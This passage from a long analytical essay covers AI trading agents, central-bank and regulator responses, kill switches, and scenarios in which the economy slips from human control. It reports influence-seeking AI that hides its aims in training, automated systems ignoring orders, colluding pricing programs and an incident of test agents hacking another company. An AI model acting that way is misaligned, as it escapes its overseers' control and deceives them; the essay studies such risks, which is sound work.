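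Firms already depend on shared technology, even where people approve the trades. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the most important AI systems. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 percent of the supplier relationships firms reported, and the three largest cloud suppliers for 79 percent. According to 凤凰网, only 24 percent of firms said they understood outside systems deeply, while 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A faulty update could therefore lead many firms to misjudge a risk at the same time, even with a person at each firm approving the result.

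### What supervisors have said and done

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall, who had imagined the trading agents Val and Flo the year before, mentioned herding as a possible risk to watch. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, saying the Bank was already running simulations and analysing scenarios (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

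The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, on which Hall sits, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading and investment, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). One main reason was that firms could not interpret or predict these systems well enough and judged that the risks to themselves outweighed the gains.

That caution might not last. The committee expected risks to grow, potentially quickly, as the technology improved and more firms planned to use it. It also worried that firms would leave costs to others out of their calculations. Suppose an agent saves a firm $10 million a year but makes a market crash slightly more likely. The firm would keep all of the savings but bear only a small part of the cost of a crash. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets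 more closely.

In her speech, Breeden asked whether the whole system could observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm could use them properly. She suggested that supervisors explore whether agents' goals could include public aims, such as a stable market, and whether markets need new limits or kill switches that apply to everyone.

She also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. Reviewing 500 decisions a day for two minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Hong Kong's regulator similarly does not require a person to approve every action, but it wants people to stay accountable and able to intervene, with controls that match an agent's powers.

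To learn how such agents behave, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market where language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and vary the conditions to see what makes their decisions more or less alike. The results could replace the invented 0.3 in the table with values measured in a simulation. As of June, the project was still under way. Because it focuses on portfolio managers, it may reveal little about agents that supply liquidity from minute to minute.

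The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June. According to Business Quarter, it covers 12 practices, on subjects such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents. These should help prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, where a single firm had poor controls. They would do less to prevent the agents of 100 well-run firms from all misreading the same announcement, because each firm's own tests could show no problem.

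By autumn the Bank of England sounded more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. In one case, described in LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*, OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The Bank was mainly concerned about cyber and operational risks. The incidents did not involve trading, but they make it harder to assume that an agent will stay within the limits its owner sets.

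Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported on 12 November that Hall thought autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall was describing what agents could do, not what they were already doing, so this is consistent with what he told the committee a year earlier. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. It wanted safeguards to grow along with agents' authority.

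According to The Legal 500, the FCA planned to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. It was not seeking new powers for the time being. Reports of near misses could be especially useful for spotting shared faults. If five firms report that their agents nearly placed huge orders on the same morning, the regulator can check whether they share a supplier, whereas each firm might see only its own error.

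### An off switch for trading agents

On 30 September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, published an article about governing AI. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes him as writing that regulation was not the right place to start, and that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first". Popowicz (2026) used a blunter headline, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. A kill switch is one possible point of intervention, but a spending limit for agents or a required pause before a large trade would also fit Bailey's words.

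European and British trading firms must already have a kill switch for their own programs, and exchanges can already halt a market. Breeden raised the possibility of a control between these two, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

If the control stopped only AI agents, someone would first have to identify them. To an exchange, an order for 400 shares at $50.10 looks the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose it. Firms could label their agents' orders, but it would be unclear whether the label should apply when an agent recommends an order and a trader approves it with one click.

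The time needed to find the cause is a more serious problem. Suppose that one morning, a faulty update makes agents at dozens of American firms misread a routine government announcement, and their selling lowers share prices by 0.3 percentage points a minute. Supervisors take 40 minutes of phone calls to discover that the firms share a supplier. Without a halt, the market would be 12 percent down by then. The existing rule stops trading for 15 minutes once the market is 7 percent down, which happens after about 23 minutes. Trading resumes in the 39th minute, so the market is only about 7.5 percent down when the supervisors find the cause and can switch off the right agents.

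If prices fell ten times as fast, the market would reach the 7 percent limit in less than three minutes. Even with two 15-minute pauses, it would fall 20 percent and close for the day after about 37 minutes, before supervisors knew what to switch off. An automatic halt can work without a diagnosis, but a switch aimed at particular agents would be of little use in a fast crash unless supervisors already knew which firms used which models. A register of suppliers, kept up to date while markets are calm, could save most of the 40 minutes supervisors would otherwise need to find out.

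Stopping the agents might also do harm. If the switch stops an agent that has bought shares and is halfway through selling futures to hedge them, about half of the shares are left unprotected against a fall in price. If agents supply much of a market's liquidity, switching them off could cause the shortage of buyers that supervisors fear. Firms would need staff or simpler programs ready to take over, and they may not keep paying for these after years without an emergency.

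A pause could work better for language-model agents than for the learning programs that withdrew from a sound fund, because the agents can read a correction, whereas those programs had to unlearn a habit. During a five-minute halt, the government could announce that the agents had misunderstood its statement, and they could revise their plans within seconds. This would work only if the agents believed the correction and nobody could fake one.

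An announcement would not help if the bad news about a bank were true. Hansen and Lee point out that investors may be right to flee a bank that can't pay its debts. They think trading halts can help against irrational herding, but rational herding is hard to stop without fixing the underlying weakness.

Agents could also move money outside share markets. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned that they might speed up transfers of deposits even when every agent works as intended. If a million customers of one bank had told their agents to keep their savings wherever they are safest, a rumour about that bank could start a million withdrawals within hours. A trading halt would not stop them, and freezing the accounts could leave people unable to pay their rent.

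*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggested that cutting an agent off from payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT could serve as a kill switch, because an agent can't do much if it can't pay for anything. Agents would face separate, stricter rules, while people would keep their existing financial freedom. The post argued that enforcement need not be perfect if most payments pass through a few networks.

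That is plausible for an agent that books hotels or buys shares through a broker. The switch would be much weaker against an agent that holds cryptocurrency and trades on a decentralised exchange, where no bank or card company has to approve a payment. It would also work only while the networks could tell an agent's payments from its owner's.

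## Arguments that the whole economy could slip from human direction, 2016 to 2026

Trading is only a small part of what firms do. They also hire staff, choose suppliers and decide what to make, and people still make most of these decisions, only as fast as they can meet and discuss them. Since 2016, several writers have asked what would happen if AI systems took over this work. In their scenarios, whole companies come to act as quickly as trading programs do now, and owners and regulators react too slowly to keep up.

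These arguments start from existing pressures and extend to where those pressures could lead. Little data exists on the later steps, so the useful test is whether each step follows from the one before.

### From fast trades to fast deals

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) stays closest to financial markets. It describes personal AI assistants that bargain with each other. If two people want the same holiday apartment, their assistants could agree within a second that one person will give it up for a payment, which that person's assistant can then spend on something they want more.

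Tomašev and colleagues think this could lead to "high-frequency negotiation", in which people want ever faster assistants for the same reason that trading firms want faster connections. They cite early research that found more capable assistants negotiate better deals. If someone spent $20,000 a year through a cheap assistant that got prices 2 percent worse, they would lose $400 a year without noticing a bad deal.

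They call a set of linked markets where agents trade a "sandbox economy". Its "permeability" is how easily events inside it affect the rest of the economy, and vice versa. If a crash halved the value of everything in the sandbox, a family with 2 percent of its savings there would lose 1 percent of its savings, while a family with 40 percent there would lose 20 percent. A separate currency for agents could act as a partial barrier. A complete barrier would make the sandbox useless, because agents could not buy anything for people.

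No single firm can decide how permeable the sandbox is. Each firm gains by connecting its agents to more customers, and the risk of a crash falls mostly on others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else.

They use the Flash Crash as a warning, but they blame it on trading algorithms more simply than the evidence allows. Their point about connections is still sound, since arbitrage did carry the fall from futures to shares. The exchange could pause E-mini trading for everyone because it ran the only market for that contract, whereas nobody would be able to pause millions of private negotiations.

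### Companies without people

In that scenario, people still tell the agents what they want. In *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy where they no longer do. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI system, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company. Output keeps growing, but the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies instead of into cars for families.

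Alexander anticipated the objection that somebody has to want the final product. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so all demand should lead back to a person. Investment should too, because people put in the first money.

He could think of two ways for this link to break by accident. One is a closed loop, in which one company makes mining robots and sells them for steel, while another mines the steel and sells it for robots. The other is a long chain in which each supplier slightly misjudges what its customer needs. If every supplier in a chain of 100 spent 99 percent of its effort on its customer's real needs, only about 37 percent of the last supplier's effort would serve the person at the start of the chain.

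The closed loop seems unlikely to arise by accident. Both companies would need land and energy from outside, and courts to protect their property, so they would depend on people for a long time. The long chain is more plausible, but a customer who stops buying still cuts off the money for the whole chain.

Alexander also thought automated companies would be almost impossible to regulate, and he mentioned The DAO as an early step towards them. The rescue of The DAO's investors suggests that he overstated the difficulty, because people changed the ledger once enough of them agreed. But they were responding to an obvious theft, and far fewer people would oppose an automated taxi service that broke the law but charged low fares.

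He did not expect his scenario to happen, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably come out of a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around weaker ones.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, described in more detail how companies could get there. His "production web" scenario appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021).

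The story begins with technology companies selling office software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, so they hand over more and more of their own work to it, and firms that don't do this fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start dealing mostly with each other, because they can agree on a contract faster than a firm that has to ask a person. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their workers, who leave with generous payments.

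By now bank transfers are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have checked. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Company directors can't tell whether their firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to survive.

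A hypothetical firm shows why directors can't simply refuse to hand decisions to software at an early stage. The firm makes 20 deals a week, and its directors have time to examine ten of them properly. Then its rivals let software close deals within minutes, and customers who want a quick answer go elsewhere. The directors respond by letting their own software close deals below $1 million, and later those below $10 million. Eventually the firm makes 20,000 deals a week. The directors can examine only one in 2,000, and the software chooses which ones they see and writes the summaries.

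Their consent has become a formality at that point. They voted for every change and could still vote to reverse them all, but doing so would drive most customers to rivals that are no more careful. That would ruin the firm without making the economy safer.

Critch compares this pressure to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. To illustrate this, he retells the story with engineers losing their work before managers. In another version, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and grow faster, so stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

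The argument is convincing about a single firm but weaker about countries. Critch describes several routes to the same ending, but this is no evidence that any of them is likely. In the fastest and least plausible version, software agents that trade in a new cryptocurrency make deals with almost every major company within five months, then win over the public with free houses. Critch took no position on how fast such a story could really happen.

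### Why people might not step in

One possible reason is that the figures would look good. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, points out that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Preventing 100 burglaries would lower the count by about 80, but making the reporting form so tedious that a quarter of the people who now report gave up would lower it by 200. A system that learned only from the count would favour the tedious form over preventing the burglaries.

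Christiano expects people to correct such measures for a while, until the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to fix. Investors would still own shares in very profitable companies and might try to do some good with the money, but their advisers would mislead them into thinking it had worked. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

The second half of his post describes a worse problem, which is that training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well in training because good performance is how it gains influence, so its owners could not identify it from its results. It might behave well for years, until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. In a quieter version, a general gives an order and finds that the automated army ignores it.

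On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that delegating work on this scale would be hard to undo. Once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, AI systems that opposed the reversal would be doing almost all the work in the world.

People might also see the problem but lack the power to fix it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If AI systems did the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed.

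Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers receive $60. AI then triples output to $300, but workers' share falls to 10 percent, or $30. The government taxes the automated firms and gives people another $60. They now have $90, 50 percent more than before, but two thirds of it depends on the government's continued goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to their citizens. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, which now needs them less.

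They also describe how expectations speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants will have to use AI.

### Bad goals or only competition

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people in charge of it intend. If misaligned AI is the only way humans could lose control of the economy, engineers could prevent this by building systems that reliably do as they are told, but that would not work if competition alone is enough to cause the loss.

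| Scenario | What drives it | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: companies without people | Firms cut costs | Not to replace staff, but serious harm needs it |
| Christiano: measurable goals | Systems learn to improve a score | Yes, in a mild form |
| Christiano: influence-seeking | Training rewards systems that hide their aims | Yes |
| Critch: production web | Firms compete on speed | Disputed |
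| Kulveit and colleagues: disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | No |
| Tomašev and colleagues: agent economy | Agents trade faster than people can check | No |

The production web is the hardest to classify. Critch blames competition, but he also writes that the firms' real objectives are opaque and came from training on productive business practices. A program that served its shareholders would report what it was doing, pay them their profits and stop when they asked, so the story seems to need at least mild misalignment. His defenders can answer that the program may be obeying the directors, who told it to work quickly and without consulting them.

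How far competition alone could move the economy away from human control depends on how much that control slows firms' growth. Suppose careful firms, which keep human control, and careless firms, which don't, each start with half the economy, and the careless firms grow 10 percent a year. After 48 years, the careless firms are almost 100 times their original size. If control lowers the careful firms' growth to 9.5 percent, they reach about 78 times their original size and still have 45 percent of the economy. If it lowers their growth to 5 percent, they reach only ten times their original size and have about 10 percent of the economy.

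Nobody seems to have measured how much human control slows down automated companies. The trading examples suggest that the effect depends on the kind of control. Having a person approve every deal slows a firm down enormously, but an automatic limit on total losses barely affects it until something goes wrong. The directors of the invented firm might have kept up with their rivals by relying on limits and having people check a random sample of deals independently of the software. But limits would not help them decide whether the firm was doing anything worthwhile, which is the kind of control Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

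### Owners, voters and resistance

People own the firms in these stories, and people write the laws. A director whose firm can't slow down alone can support a law that slows every firm. European law already does something like this by requiring all trading firms to have a kill switch, so none can undercut the others by leaving it out.

Critch's answer is that countries compete too. This matters for rules that are very expensive to follow, but less for a large economy that can refuse to let foreign firms sell there unless they follow its rules. Kulveit and colleagues answer that rich companies influence both laws and public opinion, and they cite the tobacco industry, which did so for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, so such influence can fail. But those governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and the argument is about what happens when governments no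 longer do.

The fact that people own companies is a good objection to the idea that companies could accidentally stop serving anyone. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's scenario, because owners with false information don't know when to use their rights. Ownership could also be concentrated. If a thousand families owned most automated companies and kept firm control of them, people would still direct the economy, but almost everyone would have lost their say in it.

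In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism of the work of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account of gradual risk by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that in both, each harm makes the next one worse without meeting any resistance. Historically, people have reacted to new technologies according to what they believed about them, and have often changed how those technologies developed. He expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause large social conflicts before the technology itself does, and calls this break a "social singularity".

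This is a fair criticism of any story in which society slides towards disaster without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they reply that firms and states which resist would lose out to those that don't. Christiano likewise predicted popular demands for reform, though he thought they would be badly aimed. The disagreement is about how strong resistance would be, which Jedlička's historical comparisons can't measure. He uses them to argue that more futures are possible than the scenarios allow, including ones where a trend reverses.

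The expectation that AI will replace workers could make that outcome more or less likely. The belief that AI will replace accountants discourages people from training for the job, but it could also lead accountants to campaign for a law that requires a human signature on every audit.

### Rival systems as a check

Many competing firms would own AI systems. If one firm's system cheated customers, a rival's system could expose it, and a government could use its own systems to inspect both. A single AI system would therefore be less likely to take over an economy unnoticed.

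But rivalry also causes the problem in the production web. A competitor gains by exposing a firm that sells bad batteries, but not by exposing one whose directors have stopped reading the summaries, particularly if its own directors have stopped too. Rivals also sometimes collude instead of competing, as the pricing programs did in the simulations.

Christiano also argued that a check works only if the inspector understands more than the system it inspects, or at least can't be fooled by it. If people are too slow to inspect AI systems, they will have to use other AI systems, which might have the same faults. If firms can choose between companies that sell automated audits, the auditor that approves accounts fastest and asks the fewest awkward questions will probably win the most business. A public inspector would avoid that conflict of interest, but might still use the same underlying model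 as the firms.

Rival systems are therefore a better check on one bad firm than on a habit that all firms share. How well they work will depend on who pays the inspectors and how much their models differ.

### How quickly firms hand over decisions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between better AI methods, useful products, and the changes organisations have to make before those products help much. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more people to have jobs supervising and controlling AI systems.

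The British survey of financial firms fits this view, because most firms had deployed AI agents but hardly any had given one broad autonomy. A firm can buy an agent quickly, but giving it authority over large sums means changing contracts, insurance and the duties of managers who are answerable for mistakes. The argument is about how slowly organisations change, so the large gains in AI capability since 2025 don't refute it.

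Slow adoption makes the fastest version of the production web very unlikely. It is a much weaker objection to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which works at almost any speed. People could lose influence in 40 years as surely as in four, though they would have more time to respond. The European rules on trading algorithms took more than six years from the first proposal in 2011 to taking effect in 2018, which is still much less than 40 years.

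Finance also shows that adoption can speed up once a technology is clearly cheaper. Algorithmic trading was already a large part of American share trading by the time of the Flash Crash, and regulators introduced the market access rule and price bands only afterwards. To judge how close the scenarios are, it would be more useful to know how many large decisions firms let AI systems make without a person who could realistically say no. The number of firms that use AI is a poor guide.

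### Could one system know enough to plan?

The scenarios so far mostly keep markets but remove people from them. AI might also make markets less necessary. Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI weakens his case because it can turn what people know from experience into data that others can use, and lets one decision-maker process far more of that data.

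They model the choice within a firm. Take a chain with *N* cafés, whose headquarters has the capacity to manage *K* of them closely. Each manager can put effort into her café, for example by learning what the neighbours like. Coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of extra effort by *λ*. If a manager worked without headquarters, her extra effort would keep a fraction *α* of its uncoordinated value. Once local knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership produces more value if

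*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can manage only 20 cafés closely, coordination has to multiply the value of extra effort by about 6 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters manage all 100, a multiplier of about 1.2 is enough. The real change is probably smaller, because the model assumes that the other 80 managers' effort gains nothing from working with headquarters.

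Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the result reverses if the manager's knowledge can't be transferred. She should then own the café, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to invest in it. This restates Hayek's argument in terms of contracts. The dispute is therefore about how much local knowledge AI can extract.

One early example cited as evidence is Mrs. Fields Cookies, where a computer system in the 1980s told shops when to mix dough, bake and give out free samples. More broadly, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These examples show that computers can help headquarters take decisions away from shops. They are weaker evidence about AI, and chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to demand low prices from suppliers.

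Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept several limits. AI systems can do badly in rare situations with little data, and some decisions can't wait for a message to reach the centre, which is why trading firms put their computers next to the exchange. Laws may require a person to decide, or people may prefer one. AI could also send knowledge outwards, so that a café manager had all the information held at headquarters. They still expect the exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

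A deeper reply from economists who follow Hayek is that markets create knowledge as well as collect it. Hayek later described competition as a "discovery procedure". Suppose a café owner starts selling a new breakfast for $6, and a rival then tries a smaller version for $4. Before the breakfasts go on sale, nobody knows how many people will buy them, including the customers, who have never had to choose between them and their usual toast. No AI system could collect this knowledge beforehand, because it isn't yet in anyone's head or in any database.

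A central system could run experiments too. Headquarters might sell the breakfast in 20 of its 100 cafés and compare the results, perhaps more carefully than any independent owner could. But it would test only ideas it considered promising, whereas an independent owner could risk her own money on an idea headquarters had rejected. The chain also relies on outside markets, which provide prices for coffee and rent and can bankrupt it if it plans badly. A planner for the whole economy would have no such prices unless it kept some markets.

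Researchers could test the two sides' predictions by comparing chains where an AI system at headquarters chooses what every shop sells with chains where local owners have the same system but make the choice themselves. If the centralized chains did better only while tastes and costs were stable, Hayek's followers would have the stronger case. If those chains also found more successful new products and adapted faster to sudden changes, the evidence would favor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Researchers could also ask AI systems to predict sales of new products at several prices before anyone had bought them. Accurate predictions would mean that trade was revealing less new information, at least for products similar to existing ones.

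The answer also affects who would be in control. Nobody directs the economy as a whole in the production web, whereas the people who run a few headquarters might direct much of a centralised economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that such concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. A centralised system would be easier to switch off than a web of competing firms because its location would be known. But the people who gained most from keeping it on would make that decision, and switching it off could stop deliveries to every shop it supplied.

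## What loss of control over an economic institution would look like

Officials could lose control of an economic institution in three ways. The harm might be done before anyone could stop it. Authority might pass to an AI system through valid votes and contracts. Or the institution might come to depend on a system so heavily that the people entitled to switch it off could not do so without causing too much damage.

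A remedy for one of these losses can be useless against another. A faster alarm helps with a runaway trading program, but not with a resolution that directors pass in the usual way, because nothing sets the alarm off. The losses also differ in length. An exchange that loses control for ten minutes normally regains it by the afternoon, while a bank might depend on its payment system for a decade.

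### Harm that finishes first

Suppose a large broker's trading agent misreads an announcement and sells shares worth $50 for as little as $30. The exchange's staff would probably see an alert within seconds, then take calls from angry customers. At first they would not know whether the seller had made a mistake or knew something others didn't.

They could still halt trading, disconnect the broker and cancel trades. Cancelling is quick, but it can move a loss to someone else. Say a market maker bought 10,000 of the shares at $30 and sold them a minute later at $45, for a profit of $150,000. The exchange then cancels every trade priced more than 20 percent above or below $50. This undoes her purchase but not her sale, so she has to deliver 10,000 shares that she no longer owns. If she buys them at $50, she loses $50,000, although she did nothing wrong and her buying had helped to slow the fall.

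Trades in American shares normally settle on the next business day. Until then, an exchange can mostly undo a trade by correcting records, but afterwards someone has to recover money from people who may have spent it.

Courts can review what an exchange did, but slowly. After the London Metal Exchange cancelled a day's nickel trades in March 2022, the hedge fund Elliott Associates sued over its lost profits. English judges upheld the exchange's decision in November 2023 and again on appeal in October 2024.

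As a last resort, an exchange can close. The New York Stock Exchange closed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reopened the following Monday. With all these powers, officials are unlikely to lose control of an exchange for long. Lasting harm would have to spread beyond the exchange, for example if the broker went bankrupt that morning and a bank that had lent to it failed too. Cancelling the original trades a day later would not bring back depositors who had already withdrawn their money, and a new law could only help to prevent a repeat.

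### Authority that moves by valid procedure

Company boards routinely delegate decisions, such as buying stationery, to managers without losing control. A board has lost control if it can't take that power back, or can't learn enough to know that it should.

Voting rules can make a transfer of control hard to undo. A hypothetical company has 100 million shares with one vote each. Three investment funds own 10 million shares each, and all three let the same AI system decide their votes. Holders of only 70 million shares vote at a typical annual meeting, so the system casts 30 million of the 70 million votes, or 43 percent.

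The company's managers propose letting their own AI system approve takeovers of other firms. The proposal needs only a simple majority, so if the funds' voting system supports it, just over 5 million other votes are enough to pass it. Withdrawing that power later would take three quarters of the votes cast. If the other shareholders changed their minds, they would lose even if every one of them voted, because they would have only 70 percent of the votes. The fund managers could overrule their own voting system, but they would have to notice the problem first.

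This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or planning the outcome. The thief who took control of Beanstalk with borrowed votes also followed its voting rules, but the missing money made the attack obvious within hours. Here, officials would first see an ordinary agenda item. Later, they might notice that the board had approved every takeover unchanged, using papers the system had written.

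Courts would help less than they do after a fraud. Judges mostly ask whether directors followed the rules and acted honestly and with reasonable care, so they may find nothing to overturn. Contracts the company had already signed would usually still bind it, because the other side had dealt with it in good faith. The company could sell a firm it had bought, though perhaps at a loss. New law could take years, but it would be the strongest remedy, because a legislature can decide which powers a board may never give away and how easily shareholders can recover the rest.

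It might also be hard to say who was responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes the responsible people both know the risks of an activity and can control them. AI agents weaken both assumptions. A model's developer knows some of its weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the customer may never hear about those weaknesses. In the invented company, the directors understand why they want to buy other firms and the supplier understands the model, but nobody understands both.

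Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses an agent primarily responsible and hold its suppliers partly responsible, depending on what they knew and could have prevented. (Microsoft helped fund the work, though the proposal would give suppliers like Microsoft more responsibility.) This would help after a bad takeover but would not restore the board's power, so the voting rule matters more than who is to blame.

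### Dependence

In another invented case, a bank has 300 staff who check payments that might be fraudulent. Each can check 200 a day, which is just enough for the 60,000 that need checking daily. The bank then buys an AI system that checks payments in seconds. It dismisses nobody, but it does not replace the 50 checkers who leave or change jobs each year. Meanwhile, the number of payments to check grows by 20 percent a year, because customers' own AI agents make many small purchases. If the bank switched the system off, some payments would have to wait, and each delayed payment would cost the bank $15 a day in compensation and lost business.

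| Years after the change | Payments to check per day | Payments staff could check | Cost of one day without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $0 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 50,000 | $330,000 |
| 2 | 86,400 | 40,000 | $696,000 |
| 3 | 103,680 | 30,000 | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 149,300 | 10,000 | $2.1 million |

Suppose the system develops a fault that costs $500,000 a day in missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments. Engineers can fix it in a day, whether or not the system is running. If the fault appeared after one year, the bank would switch the system off because that would be cheaper than leaving it on. If it appeared after two years, the bank would leave the system running, even though it still had 200 trained checkers.

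A longer repair makes shutting the system down much more expensive relative to tolerating the fault, because waiting payments pile up. In year five, ten days without the system would cost about $115 million, compared with $5 million for ten days of the fault. The directors would be right to leave the system on. They would still have all their original legal powers, but they could not sensibly use their power to switch it off.

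Officials would have seen nothing alarming as they lost control of the bank, because its costs were falling and payments were clearing faster. The earliest warning sign would have been that nobody had recently tried to run the bank for a day without the AI system.

A supervisor could close the bank, but that would stop the same payments. Moving the customers to another bank would help only if it had spare capacity and used a different system. Courts could award compensation but not process payments. A new law could require every bank to keep a fallback, so that a careful bank would not have higher costs than its rivals, but hundreds of people would need training, which could not be done by Monday. Given a year or more, the bank could end its dependence on the system, but money it had already sent to fraudsters would be harder to recover.

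Hiring would be expensive, because the bank would need about 580 checkers, almost twice as many as it had at the start, to bring the cost of a day's shutdown below $500,000 in year five. A simple fallback program would do better. Suppose it approved small payments to people the customer had paid before, and these made up 85 percent of all payments. The 50 remaining staff could check 10,000 of the other 22,400, and delaying the rest would cost about $186,000. Even if the program missed $100,000 of fraud, the bank could again afford to switch the AI system off.

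Dependence threatens control when a system that people can't switch off also makes the decisions. Banks already depend on electricity, for example, but an electricity company does not decide which customers may move their money.

### Signs that officials could measure

An institution could track how close it is to any of these situations with a few figures.

| Sign | How to measure it | When to worry |
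|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of a fault until a person recognises it | It is longer than serious harm would take |
| Share of decisions reviewed | Decisions that a person examines, out of all decisions | It keeps falling, or the system chooses which ones people see |
| How often reviewers overrule the system | Reviewed decisions that a person changes | It nears zero, and reviewers also miss planted errors |
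| Last successful test without the system | Date of the last full working day without it | The test is years old or covered only easy work |
| Cost of a one-day shutdown | Losses during such a test, or an estimate | It exceeds the daily cost of a serious fault |

Time to detection matters most for fast harm. The figures on review and overruling help show whether a board still makes its own decisions, and the last two signs measure dependence. British regulators already require banks to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service and test whether they can stay within it, so those figures would not need an entirely new kind of supervision.

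Reviewing a small share of decisions can be enough to estimate how often a system makes mistakes. If people check 300 decisions chosen at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the system gets fewer than 1 percent wrong. This holds whether it makes 20,000 decisions a week or 20 million. But a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a disastrous error that happens once in a million decisions, and the result means nothing if the system can influence which decisions are checked.

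The overrule rate is the easiest figure to misread, because reviewers who never overrule a system may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking its decisions. Some airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens by inserting false images of weapons, and a bank could test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose the reviewers overrule 0.5 percent of the system's decisions and catch only 20 of 100 planted errors. If the planted errors resemble real ones and every overruling is correct, the system is wrong about 2.5 percent of the time, and reviewers miss four fifths of its mistakes.

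Firms would have reason to make some of these numbers look better than they are. For example, a manager who wants a good result can hold the test on a quiet Sunday, so supervisors should choose the day.

### How long people took to notice in 2026

Two incidents in 2026, neither involving a market, give some idea of how long people can take to notice AI agents acting outside their limits.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The agents did much of the work within 13 hours. OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that models under test had already reached the open internet by 26 May, and that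 a team at OpenAI noticed.

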